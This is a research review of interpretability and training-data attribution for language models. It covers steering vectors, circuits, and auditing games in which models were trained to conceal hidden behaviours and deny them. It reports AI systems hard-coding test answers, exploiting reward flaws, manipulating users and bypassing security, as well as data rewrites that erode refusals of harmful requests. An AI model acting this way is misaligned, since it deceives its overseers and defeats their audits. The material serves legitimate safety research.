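The log-odds version also omits part of what an influence function is meant to estimate. The model was trained on cross-entropy loss, and the factor 1 − p correctly reflects how little one more training step on a token it already predicts confidently would change the model. Dropping the factor may still help find the documents that taught the fact, since a token that has little effect now could have had a large effect earlier in training, but this needs to be checked by retraining.

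Yu and colleagues ran a retraining test on FTRACE-TREX, an existing fact-tracing benchmark. They deleted the highest-ranked documents, retrained eight times with different seeds and measured the drop in factual accuracy. At the largest number of deletions, switching to log-odds increased the drop for TRAK from 8% to 40%. Using log-odds and keeping only the top ten tokens increased it from 7% to 23% for gradient dot products and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. This is much stronger evidence than recall on invented facts, because it shows that the new rankings find documents the model depended on. Nearly all the improvement came from the log-odds. Keeping only the top ten tokens changed the drop by at most six points in either direction, so it may suit the CATT documents better than ordinary text.

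### When methods disagree

If several methods agreed on which examples were important, one might trust them more. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five tasks. The methods belong to four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from separate models, and shared words. For each model and task, they compared how the methods ranked 1,000 random training documents.

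Methods from different families agreed little. The rank correlation between gradient methods and embedding methods was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for word overlap paired with embeddings. The pattern was similar across models and tasks.

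Even within the gradient family, plain gradient similarity and influence functions had a negligible rank correlation, yet each predicted the other's pairwise choices well. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of examples without agreeing on the full ranking. But two rankings that order most random pairs the same way must also correlate. A simpler explanation may be that the predictor was fitted separately for each query and could reverse a ranking. The methods could therefore agree on some queries and give nearly opposite orders on others, so that the correlations average out to about zero. If so, the high accuracy doesn't make one method a safe substitute for the other.

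Attribution methods can disagree without all being wrong. Similarity and influence are different quantities, so an embedding and an influence function can both be accurate and still rank documents differently. Most of 1,000 random documents will also have almost no effect on a given answer, and a correlation over the full list depends largely on how the methods happen to order those documents. But if two methods are meant to estimate the same leave-one-out effect and their rankings are unrelated, at least one of them estimates it badly, and only an intervention on the training data can show which.

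Agreement between attribution methods in the same family doesn't prove that an attribution is correct, since the methods can agree because they share the same assumptions. The low agreement between families also supports Grosse and colleagues' warning about using a word search to shortlist documents before computing gradients.

### Errors that build up during training

Methods that follow the training run make fewer assumptions about the finished model, but they have their own errors. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured these errors against a narrower version of the leave-one-out effect. They removed an example from a single training step and replayed all the other steps with the same data in the same order. This eliminates most of the random variation between runs.

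The largest avoidable error came from assuming the wrong optimiser. Older methods use formulas that assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each update is the gradient times the learning rate. Most language models train with AdamW, whose updates also depend on past gradients. Deng and colleagues developed AdamW-influence to account for this. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects.

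| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimiser roughly doubled the correlation in these cases, but it remained low for Llama at the higher learning rate. Most of the remaining error comes from treating the effect of each update as linear. In tests on small image classifiers, this error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the removed example and the end of training. Scores for examples seen early in a long run are therefore probably the least reliable, which seriously limits their use for tracing a behaviour back to the start of pretraining.

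Deng and colleagues derived a way to estimate the approximation's error on each example without retraining. The correlation between these estimates and the size of the actual errors was between 0.83 and 0.89, so they can be used to flag examples where the approximation is likely to be inaccurate.

### Deleting examples and rewriting them

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, asked whether the training examples that influence functions select are useful for changing a model's behaviour. They studied whether models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and usually selected 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking.

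They then retrained each model after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, or keeping the prompts and replacing the responses with refusals or the opposite behaviour. Deleting or upweighting the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, some in the wrong direction, and other weights did not produce a clearer pattern. Replacing the responses strongly shifted the model's behaviour towards that of the new responses, and did so more than replacing the responses in random examples.

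A smaller experiment on refusing harmful requests gave a similar result in OLMo2-7B. These are the scores on HarmBench, a test of whether a model resists harmful requests, where higher is safer and the original model scored 0.841:

| Change | Examples predicted to help refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
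| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Selection made less difference on some other tests. On one set of harmful prompts, rewriting random examples to comply lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.346, and rewriting the selected examples lowered it to 0.334. Rewriting the selected examples to refuse also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

Rewriting an example gives the model something new to learn, so the effect of rewriting doesn't show that the original response caused the behaviour. Rewriting the examples predicted to weaken a behaviour was often effective as well, which suggests that the ranking found prompts on relevant subjects but was less reliable about whether their responses strengthened or weakened the behaviour. One selected prompt, for instance, was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. Deletion may have had a weak effect because the model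 could learn the same thing from the remaining 97.5% of the data.

Blank and colleagues' work on sycophancy is consistent with this, since reversing preference pairs had a far larger effect than deleting high-scoring ones. But they reversed all the pairs, so their result is no evidence that attribution identified the right ones.

### Judging attribution by its use

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that attribution should instead be judged by whether it helps developers discover what makes data useful and turn this into rules for choosing new data. The examples that taught a model a skill may be useless to it afterwards, while others become useful only once it has learned the basics. A list of influential examples from one run is therefore a poor guide to choosing data for the next, unless someone works out what the examples have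 in common.

A 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to trace toxic output in Pythia-160M, a small model trained on a billion tokens. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text. After separating these, the researchers penalised about 2% of tokens during pretraining, which cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to a billion parameters.

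This is a clear case of attribution leading to a useful intervention, and like the CATT results it suggests that whole documents are often too coarse a unit. But all the models trained on the same corpus. Matlin and colleagues note that it is unknown whether the rule would work on new text, or whether a low-compute toxicity classifier would have done as well with the same total computation.

A developer with a limited budget can sensibly test whether an attribution is useful, but someone who wants to know why a model behaves as it does still needs retraining tests. Matlin and colleagues separate the claim that certain data contributed in the past from the claim that similar data will help in future. An estimate of the first doesn't establish the second, and a successful change to the data doesn't confirm the explanation that prompted it.

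They report no experiments of their own, but they say their position would be wrong if rules derived from attribution couldn't beat classifiers and other simple selection methods on a new corpus, given the same total resources, including those used for attribution.

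## Using the methods together on one behaviour

Someone who has already found an attention head or a direction behind a behaviour can use training-data attribution to ask which training examples produced it. The query is then the strength of that head or direction, rather than an output such as the log-probability of "(B)". Steering and circuit tracing also combine well, because a steering vector provides a precisely defined effect to trace.

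### From a component to its training data

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traced attention heads back to pretraining text. It mostly studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "A B" has already occurred and "A" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "B".

The method needs a function f that measures how well the head does this, for instance by how much attention it pays to the token after the earlier "A". An influence function then scores each training sequence z by its effect on f:

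score(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ contains only the head's weights, and EK-FAC approximates H. A positive score means that giving z more weight in training should strengthen the head.

Chen and colleagues tested the scores in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They scored all the training data from the period when the heads emerge, then repeated the training with the same data order and random seeds. Blocking the updates from high-scoring sequences, at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the heads. Duplicating those sequences made the heads emerge sooner. Doing the same with random sequences had almost no effect.

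This is good evidence that the scores identify data that influences the heads. But the heads eventually reached similar strength in all the models, and they still grew somewhat when the researchers blocked a random 95% of the sequences during part of this period. The high-scoring sequences seem to affect when an induction head forms more than whether it forms.

Many of the top sequences were highly repetitive text, such as XML, database rows and strings of nonsense. To test whether the repetition itself was responsible, Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the smallest model's top 2,000 sequences and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10% to 16%. In the largest model, the generated text worked better than text based on that model's own top sequences.

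The same interventions also changed how well the models used earlier text to predict later text, an ability known as in-context learning. Chen and colleagues treat this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, though they concede there may be hidden confounders. For example, repetitive text could strengthen the heads and in-context learning separately. Ablating the heads in a finished model is a cleaner test. They cite a study that did this and found that performance fell.

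The scores also miss indirect effects. An induction head relies on earlier heads that copy information from the previous token. Training text that produces those earlier heads could be essential and still get a low score, because the scores use gradients for only the induction head's own weights.

### Behaviours without a known circuit

For most behaviours, nobody has identified a head as well understood as an induction head. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, therefore trace a simple formula that approximates the behaviour. They studied refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) to predict the log-probability of "I can't" from 75 SAE features:

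W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

X contains the feature strengths on a set of test prompts, Y contains the log-probabilities, and W contains one coefficient for each feature. To score a fine-tuning example, the researchers take a single training step on it and estimate how W changes. The step can change W by changing how strongly the model activates the features (X) or how readily it refuses (Y).

In one training example, a user asks for a story about murdering a warthog and the model refuses. Training on this example strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for violent scenes, as expected. It also had two side effects that a reader would not expect from its text. It strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for religious and ethnic groups, and it moved a feature for copyright permission towards compliance.

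However, the formula approximates the model poorly, so an attribution that is correct for the formula can still be wrong for the model. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, the formula predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, while always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 68.0%. It beat this baseline by more on a balanced set of harmful prompts, scoring 63.9% against 50%.

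Habibi and colleagues also had people review the examples the method flagged and remove those that mainly affected unrelated features. The model fine-tuned on the rest responded appropriately to 84.0% of 200 prompts, compared with 79.5% for a model fine-tuned on everything and 85.0% for the original model. The researchers ran only one seed and didn't compare the result with removing random examples, so, as they acknowledge, the nine-prompt gain over fine-tuning on everything may only reflect a smaller or differently balanced training set.

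The query can also be a single direction. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) replace the test example with a probe direction or an SAE feature, because a query based on one example tends to favour training texts with similar wording. They tested this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model misbehave much more widely. The rankings were about as good as those from ordinary influence functions. They also show that simpler scores computed from a probe are first-order approximations of the full method. These scores did comparably well and were more than ten times faster to compute.

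So far, then, the main gain is speed. Any fault in the direction also affects the ranking. If a "norms" vector mostly promotes the letter C, as some of the NormBank vectors did, the method will pick out training examples that promote the letter C.

### The circuit that carries a steering vector

Braun found that quite different vectors can steer a behaviour about equally well. To find out why, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced the effects of a refusal vector through the model. They ran the same prompt with and without steering and applied EAP-IG to the difference between the runs. Because a refusal takes many tokens, they scored every position where the steered and unsteered models preferred different next tokens, then averaged the scores.

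In three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, 8% to 11% of the edges after the steering layer recovered 85% of the steering effect. In two of the models, the researchers compared three vectors: a difference in means and two learned by gradient descent. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but a larger circuit for one vector typically contained at least 90% of the edges in a smaller circuit for another. Each vector also worked through the circuits found for the others, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. So quite different vectors can act through much the same components, at least when they are applied at the same layer.

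Cheng and colleagues also separated the effect of steering on which tokens attention reads from and on the content it carries from them. Freezing the attention patterns at their unsteered values reduced the effect of steering by an average of 8.8%, while freezing the content reduced it by 64%. Steering therefore mostly changes the content the heads carry and has little effect on which tokens they read from. For some heads, they calculated what the steering vector alone would make the head write, and found that this output promoted words such as "forbidden" even when the vector itself promoted nothing recognisable.

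In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) asked whether the components that carry the effect of steering also produce the behaviour without steering. They studied refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and split the model at the layer where each steering vector is applied. A reconstruction circuit before that layer rebuilds the activation's component along the vector after an intervention disturbs it. A transmission circuit after that layer carries the effect of steering to the output.

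| | Refusal | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Edges in the reconstruction circuit | 699 | 14,656 |
| Share of the component it recovers | 99% | 77% |
| Edges in the transmission circuit | 8,000 | 2,998 |
| Share of the steering effect it recovers | 87% | 92% |

For refusal, the vector seems close to the model's own mechanism. The researchers ablated a larger set of 3,000 early edges, which removed the model's preference for refusing, and then restored only the component along the vector. This brought back 94% of what the ablation had removed. Knowing the vector also let them search for the circuit in two stages, before and after the vector's layer. This search needed about half as many edges as a direct search from input to output to reach similar faithfulness.

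The effect of steering on sycophancy was just as easy to trace. Steering lowered a judge's average rating from 80.2 to 38.7. The rating was 39.4 when only the 2,998 edges could carry the effect and 80.0 when the researchers blocked those edges. But the vector accounted for much less of the natural behaviour. The researchers instructed the model to be sycophantic and replaced part or all of its activations at one layer with the values they would have had under the opposite instruction. Replacing only the component along the vector removed 30% of the model's shift towards sycophantic answers, replacing everything else removed 49%, and replacing both removed 81%.

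The sycophancy vector is therefore an effective way to control the behaviour, but it is not most of what drives it. A circuit that worked directly from the two instructions needed about 100,000 edges to reach 77% faithfulness. These results come from one model, which the researchers had instructed to be sycophantic. A model that changes its answer to "hydrogen" because a user prefers it may rely on different components, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with that prompt.

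### Recovering single examples from steering

Steering can also stand in for the many training runs that datamodels require. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, assign the training examples to overlapping subsets and learn a small steering operation for each subset k:

steered logits = o + B(h)a_k

Here o is the model's original logits, h is its activation at one layer, B is a small network shared by all the subsets, and a_k is a matrix specific to subset k. Training rewards each operation for making its subset's text more probable, penalises it for changing predictions on other text, and encourages the effects of the subsets to add up.

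For a query, the researchers apply each operation in turn and measure how much it lowers the loss. This gives far fewer measurements than there are examples (1,000 subsets and about 11.4 million examples in the largest setting), so many sets of scores would fit the measurements. To choose among them, STRIDE assumes that only a few examples matter and favours scores whose absolute values have a small sum.

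Suppose six examples, A to F, form the subsets ABC, ADE, BDF and CEF, and the measured effects are 0.6, 0, 0.6 and 0. A score of 0.6 for B and zero for the rest fits these measurements. Scores of 0.3 for A, C, D and F, −0.6 for E and zero for B also fit. The absolute values add up to 0.6 for the first set of scores and 1.8 for the second. The method selects the scores with the smallest total, so it attributes the effect to B.

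STRIDE had linear datamodeling scores of 0.16 to 0.18 on four models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 for LoGra. On the largest model, STRIDE took 9.9 hours, compared with an estimated 52 for LoGra. On fine-tuning data, STRIDE had the best score on two of four datasets.

Dagli and colleagues use retrained models only to test STRIDE's finished scores, not to learn the steering operations, although they describe the method as grounded in retraining. In that test, an LDS below 0.2 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Each steering operation imitates extra training on a subset, and they judge it by how well the model then predicts that subset's text. STRIDE's training encourages the additivity that the LDS assumes, so the LDS can't show whether the method misses examples that matter only in combination.

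A test with leaked benchmark questions is more informative. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on web text containing copies of mathematics problems, then looked for those copies among the examples with the most extreme scores. LoGra alone found 62% of them, and LoGra and STRIDE together found 74%, compared with about 1% by chance. A text encoder found even more, but at similar rates whether or not the model had memorised the problem (90% and 94%). The encoder was detecting identical text, which isn't evidence that the text affected the model.

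### Reading the topic of fine-tuning from activations

Steering can reveal something about fine-tuning data that the investigator has never seen. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of unrelated web text through models before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted one set of middle-layer activations from the other and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. They use their method, the Activation Difference Lens, to find the words each average difference promotes. They also steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the difference to its activations while the model answers ordinary requests.

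One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. The difference promoted words such as "culinary". When steered, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with the start of a cake recipe.

The researchers gave these results to an AI agent that had to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With the results and five chances to question the models, the agent identified the general topic for 91% of them. Without the results, it did so for 39%, even with fifty chances. It recovered the details less often, scoring at least four out of five for 30% of the models with the results and 1% without.

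The method works because the fine-tuning was narrow. When every training example concerns cakes, a model can lower its loss by favouring cakes in every context. Minder and colleagues checked this by resetting the fine-tuned models' activations to their original values along the difference. The models then predicted their fine-tuning data less well and, in two of three cases, predicted other text better. Mixing an equal amount of ordinary text into the fine-tuning data stopped the agent from reliably finding the topic, and broad chat training left little or no trace.

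An investigator should therefore not expect the same success with a commercial model. Organisers of auditing games also often create the hidden behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, so an investigator may win by detecting a trace that ordinary training wouldn't leave. The lens finds only a topic, so identifying the training examples responsible for the behaviour still requires the data and an attribution method.

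### A model built to explain itself

The methods described so far all examine a model after training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, instead built Steerling-8B so that users can trace each output to words in the prompt, to concepts and to training text. It is a diffusion model, which learns by filling in masked tokens and can generate several tokens at once.

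Steerling scores each prompt token using integrated gradients along a gradual path from a mask token to the real one. The mask is a sensible way to represent a missing word because masked tokens appeared throughout the model's training.

Just before the output, the model splits its final activation into known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder. A language model had named the more than 33,000 known concepts from tags on training text. The output step is linear, so a token's logit is exactly the sum of the three contributions. For example, if known concepts contribute 3.5, unknown ones 2.0 and the remainder 0.5, the logit is 6.0. Madsen and colleagues would count 92% of this logit as coming from concepts, but only 58% comes from concepts with names.

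The sum is exact for the real model, which is an advantage over attribution graphs. But it covers only the last step and doesn't explain how earlier layers activated those concepts.

A small network converts the activations for a passage of output into the format of a separate text encoder, and a search returns the most similar of about 11 billion training passages. In a test, when given a passage's own embedding, the search returned that passage in its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This confirms that the search works, but does not show whether the passages it returns influenced the output.

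Madsen and colleagues say that this part is a proxy for influence, not a causal account. Evidence from other models suggests that it may be a weak proxy. In *LoRIF*, hidden-state similarity barely correlated with retraining results on GPT-2, and the encoder in Dagli and colleagues' test found leaked problems whether or not they had any effect. Similarity might be more informative in Steerling, because its activations are organised around concepts. To test this, someone would have to train two smaller versions, one without the retrieved passages and one without equally similar passages that the search ranked lower, and compare them.

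### Audits of production models

Developers have begun using several of these methods on models they release. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, lists attribution graphs, SAE features and activation oracles among the tools Anthropic tried in its alignment assessment. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

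*White-Box Interpretability* is a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. It reports that an automated system flagged training transcripts in which features were unusually active. These included cases of manipulation, bypassing security, and rule-breaking during which guilt features were active. In separate tests, steering with positive-emotion vectors increased destructive actions, while steering with negative-emotion vectors reduced them.

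This example shows why an audit needs more than one method. If guilt acts like the other negative emotions, the steering tests suggest that it holds the model back from breaking rules, and the guilt features may only be responding to what the model is already doing. Someone who read only the transcripts might suspect instead that guilt-like states contribute to rule-breaking. Rerunning the flagged transcripts with the guilt features removed would test guilt's effect more directly.

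### When agreement counts as evidence

Suppose two methods each identify the wrong dataset 20% of the time. Both will be wrong only 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if every error comes from a faulty direction that both methods use. In the second case, their agreement makes the result no more reliable than either method alone.

Shared parts like this are common when one method's output becomes another's target. A steering vector, the circuit it acts through and the training examples that strengthen it may all agree because they all depend on the same vector. Steerling used the same encoder to label the training text with concepts and to produce the embeddings that the search compares, so the named concepts and the retrieved passages will tend to match even if neither explains the output. Two gradient methods can also share a linear approximation, and both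 be wrong where it is inaccurate.

Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when the second could easily have contradicted the first. Chen and colleagues' retraining experiments meet this standard, because if the influence scores had been wrong, retraining would not have changed when the heads emerged. Cheng and colleagues' exchange of circuits also meets it. They found the circuits with gradients but tested them by running the model, and one vector's circuit could have failed to produce another vector's effect.

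For the helium question, an investigator could use patching to find the heads that carry the user's opinion, then score preference pairs by their effect on those heads. They would then reverse the highest-scoring pairs, retrain, and compare the result with that of reversing the same number of random pairs. If the scores are right, reversing the chosen pairs should weaken the heads more and make the model stick with helium more often. If the model improves but the heads stay as strong, the pairs matter for some other reason, and the proposed link between the data and the circuit is wrong.

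## Comparing methods by how well they explain

An AxBench score of 0.87 for a steering method, a CMD of 0.03 for a circuit and an LDS of 0.18 for a data attribution are not comparable, because the first concerns the output, the second the circuit's match with the full model and the third the results of retraining. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers score methods differently even when their uses overlap. A sparse autoencoder feature, a circuit and a steering vector can all help someone change the same output, but researchers judge the feature's dictionary by reconstruction error, the circuit by faithfulness and the vector by the change in behaviour.

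A shared standard has to be a task that any kind of explanation might help with. Counterfactual simulatability is how far an explanation helps someone predict what the model does when the input changes. In an auditing game, an investigator must find a behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a model. User studies test whether explanations help people with a job such as fixing an error. In each case, the number to look at is the uplift:

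uplift = performance with the explanation − performance without it

A capable investigator may do well with no explanation at all, so a high score by itself is weak evidence that a tool helped.

### Plausible and accurate explanations

An explanation can be plausible to a reader without identifying what caused the behaviour. For example, Haiku's output described adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, which was plausible but inconsistent with its attribution graph. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers often show that a method's output makes sense to people but pay less attention to whether it matches the model, which rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

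Predictions can separate two explanations of the same behaviour. In the helium example, describing hydrogen without naming it helped show whether the model was following the user's opinion or copying a letter. However, two explanations that predict the same result for every edit will get the same score, even if they describe different mechanisms.

### Finding odd behaviours in real conversations

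Most earlier tests of this kind planted a hint in the prompt and asked whether it had changed the answer, so everyone knew the likely cause in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, wanted behaviours whose causes nobody had chosen. They take the standard of counterfactual simulatability from 2023 work by Yanda Chen and colleagues, and apply it with an automated pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits):

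1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and looks for something unexpected that happens in at least 30% of them. It then writes a yes/no question for deciding whether an answer shows the behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes. It usually tries 10 to 15 edits.
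4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including max, then adds min. The call randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, the error occurred in 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Gemma evidently inferred the range from the parameter names instead of working through the arithmetic.

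This is a good explanation of the behaviour, though it doesn't identify any part of the network. Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as correct answers, because many of the agent's written explanations probably contain mistakes or leave out important causes. Each test item claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was at most 15, and they discard the cases in between. The false claims are plausible, since they come from edits that the agent thought worth trying.

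### Three tools that didn't help

Karvonen and colleagues then gave an AI predictor the original conversation and one claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, the predictor was also allowed up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. The three tools were an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which is trained to describe an activation in ordinary prose; and a sparse autoencoder with labelled features.

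The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved on reading the transcript, and two of them made Gemini perform much worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with more or fewer tool calls, and without the filters Karvonen and colleagues used to remove confounded or unstable cases. They also had another model spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this produced no uplift.

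The tools did affect the predictors' answers. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than four in five of those changes were towards "this edit won't matter". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Weighted by the number of claims, overall accuracy was about two points lower with the tool.

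A plausible description can mislead, as in a case involving Twitch, a video-streaming site. A user asked what goals streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma called a tool with the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default removed the behaviour. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned well-known streamers. Given these descriptions, the predictor attributed Gemma's choice to xqc's fame, and its probability for the correct claim fell from 0.56 to 0.32. Without the descriptions, it had identified that the name appeared only in the default setting.

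The descriptions nearly always covered both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, Opus found an explicit statement that one caused the other in only three (0.6%). Reading the description of every token, instead of just those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Weaker clues were more common, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved its AUROC by only 0.001.

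One possible reason is that each description concerns one activation, and knowing what a model represents at two places doesn't establish that one representation led to the other. The link between them may exist only in the weights and the connections between components, or it may be present in the activations in a form these tools don't extract. In the latter case, better training or better questions could help. Karvonen and colleagues leave this open.

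Their test excludes steering and activation patching. The correct answer to each item is the outcome of an intervention, so a predictor that could intervene on the prompt or the activations might approximate the experiment instead of predicting its outcome. This rule is fair for the test, but it means the null result is not evidence about steering. An attribution graph could probably satisfy the rule, because building one requires only a run on the original prompt and gradients through that prompt's local replacement model. The graph would also estimate how much one feature contributed to another, which the descriptions did not do. It is unknown whether that would help the predictor.

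The highest score a tool could reach is also unknown, since some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them. The test is also limited because every item has a clean edit that settles it, so someone with access to the model could run the experiment instead. Karvonen and colleagues defend the test as a stand-in for cases where no such edit exists, such as whether a model suspected an evaluation without mentioning it. If a tool fails on questions whose answers can be checked, there is little reason to trust it in those cases.

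### Asking the model itself

The same data can train a model to predict how edits affect its own answers. After this training, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did about as well as Opus on new cases. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about one of them, the two predicted that model's behaviour equally well, so they found no sign that a model has special access to its own workings.

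Training the models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made specific, confident claims about what an edit would do, and many of those claims were wrong. An improvement in a weak predictor's score therefore doesn't show that an explanation is accurate.

Another defence of interpretability tools is that they suggest hypotheses nobody would have thought of. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for the five most likely causes. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases are too few to dismiss the defence, but they suggest that choosing between hypotheses is often harder than coming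 up with them.

### Auditing games

An auditing game has a known answer because its organisers put the behaviour in the model. The earliest games used teams of people. In one from 2025, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. Such games are hard to repeat because people who know the answer can't play again.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with an AI agent and built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two ways of hiding them. The behaviours include deferring to users even when they are wrong, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The researchers instilled each behaviour by training on either example conversations or invented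 documents that describe the model as having it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by imitating answers that reveal nothing or with KTO, which also penalises confessions.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and, in most configurations, had one extra tool. After its investigation, it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times for each model in each of 13 configurations. These are some of the average success rates:

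| Extra tool | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None (default) | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | The target continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | The tool fixes the first words of the target's reply | 51.6% |
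| Petri transcripts | The agent reads conversations from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The agent sees the reply with and without an honesty vector | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Tools that use activations helped only on models that had learned from documents and then been trained by imitation not to confess, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the KTO models, they made the agent slightly worse. The documents may make the game easier, because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that are easy to find, and text completion suits models that learned their behaviour by continuing text.

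An auditing game also differs from CHIVE because it tests whether an agent can discover what a model does, and the agent can succeed without learning why. A tool that reveals a model's pro-Russia bias might not help anyone predict which prompt change would remove it.

### Why a good tool can fail an investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues first tuned their tools by checking whether the tools' output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. They found that tools that passed this check often failed to help the agent, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap and attribute to three causes.

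When the agent had a text completion tool without generated prompts, it never called the tool in two thirds of runs, and its overall success rate was no better than with chat alone. In the successful version, a second model wrote many varied prompts and the tool returned all the results at once. Both versions gave the agent the same access to the target, so most of the gain came from making the tool easier to use well.

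Sometimes the output misled the agent. Under honesty steering, models often confessed to faults they didn't have. The agent noticed that the steered and unsteered replies differed and spent its time on the false confession. It made a similar mistake with the Petri transcripts. In runs where it read the summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did by default, and in half of those runs it used its questions to pursue ideas from the transcripts.

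And sometimes the evidence was right but the agent didn't see what it meant. One model had learned to hard-code the expected answers to programming tests. Its sparse autoencoder features referred to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. In a more successful case, features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It then found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. (Two of the tools that generate prompts found the same bias in 15 of 16.)

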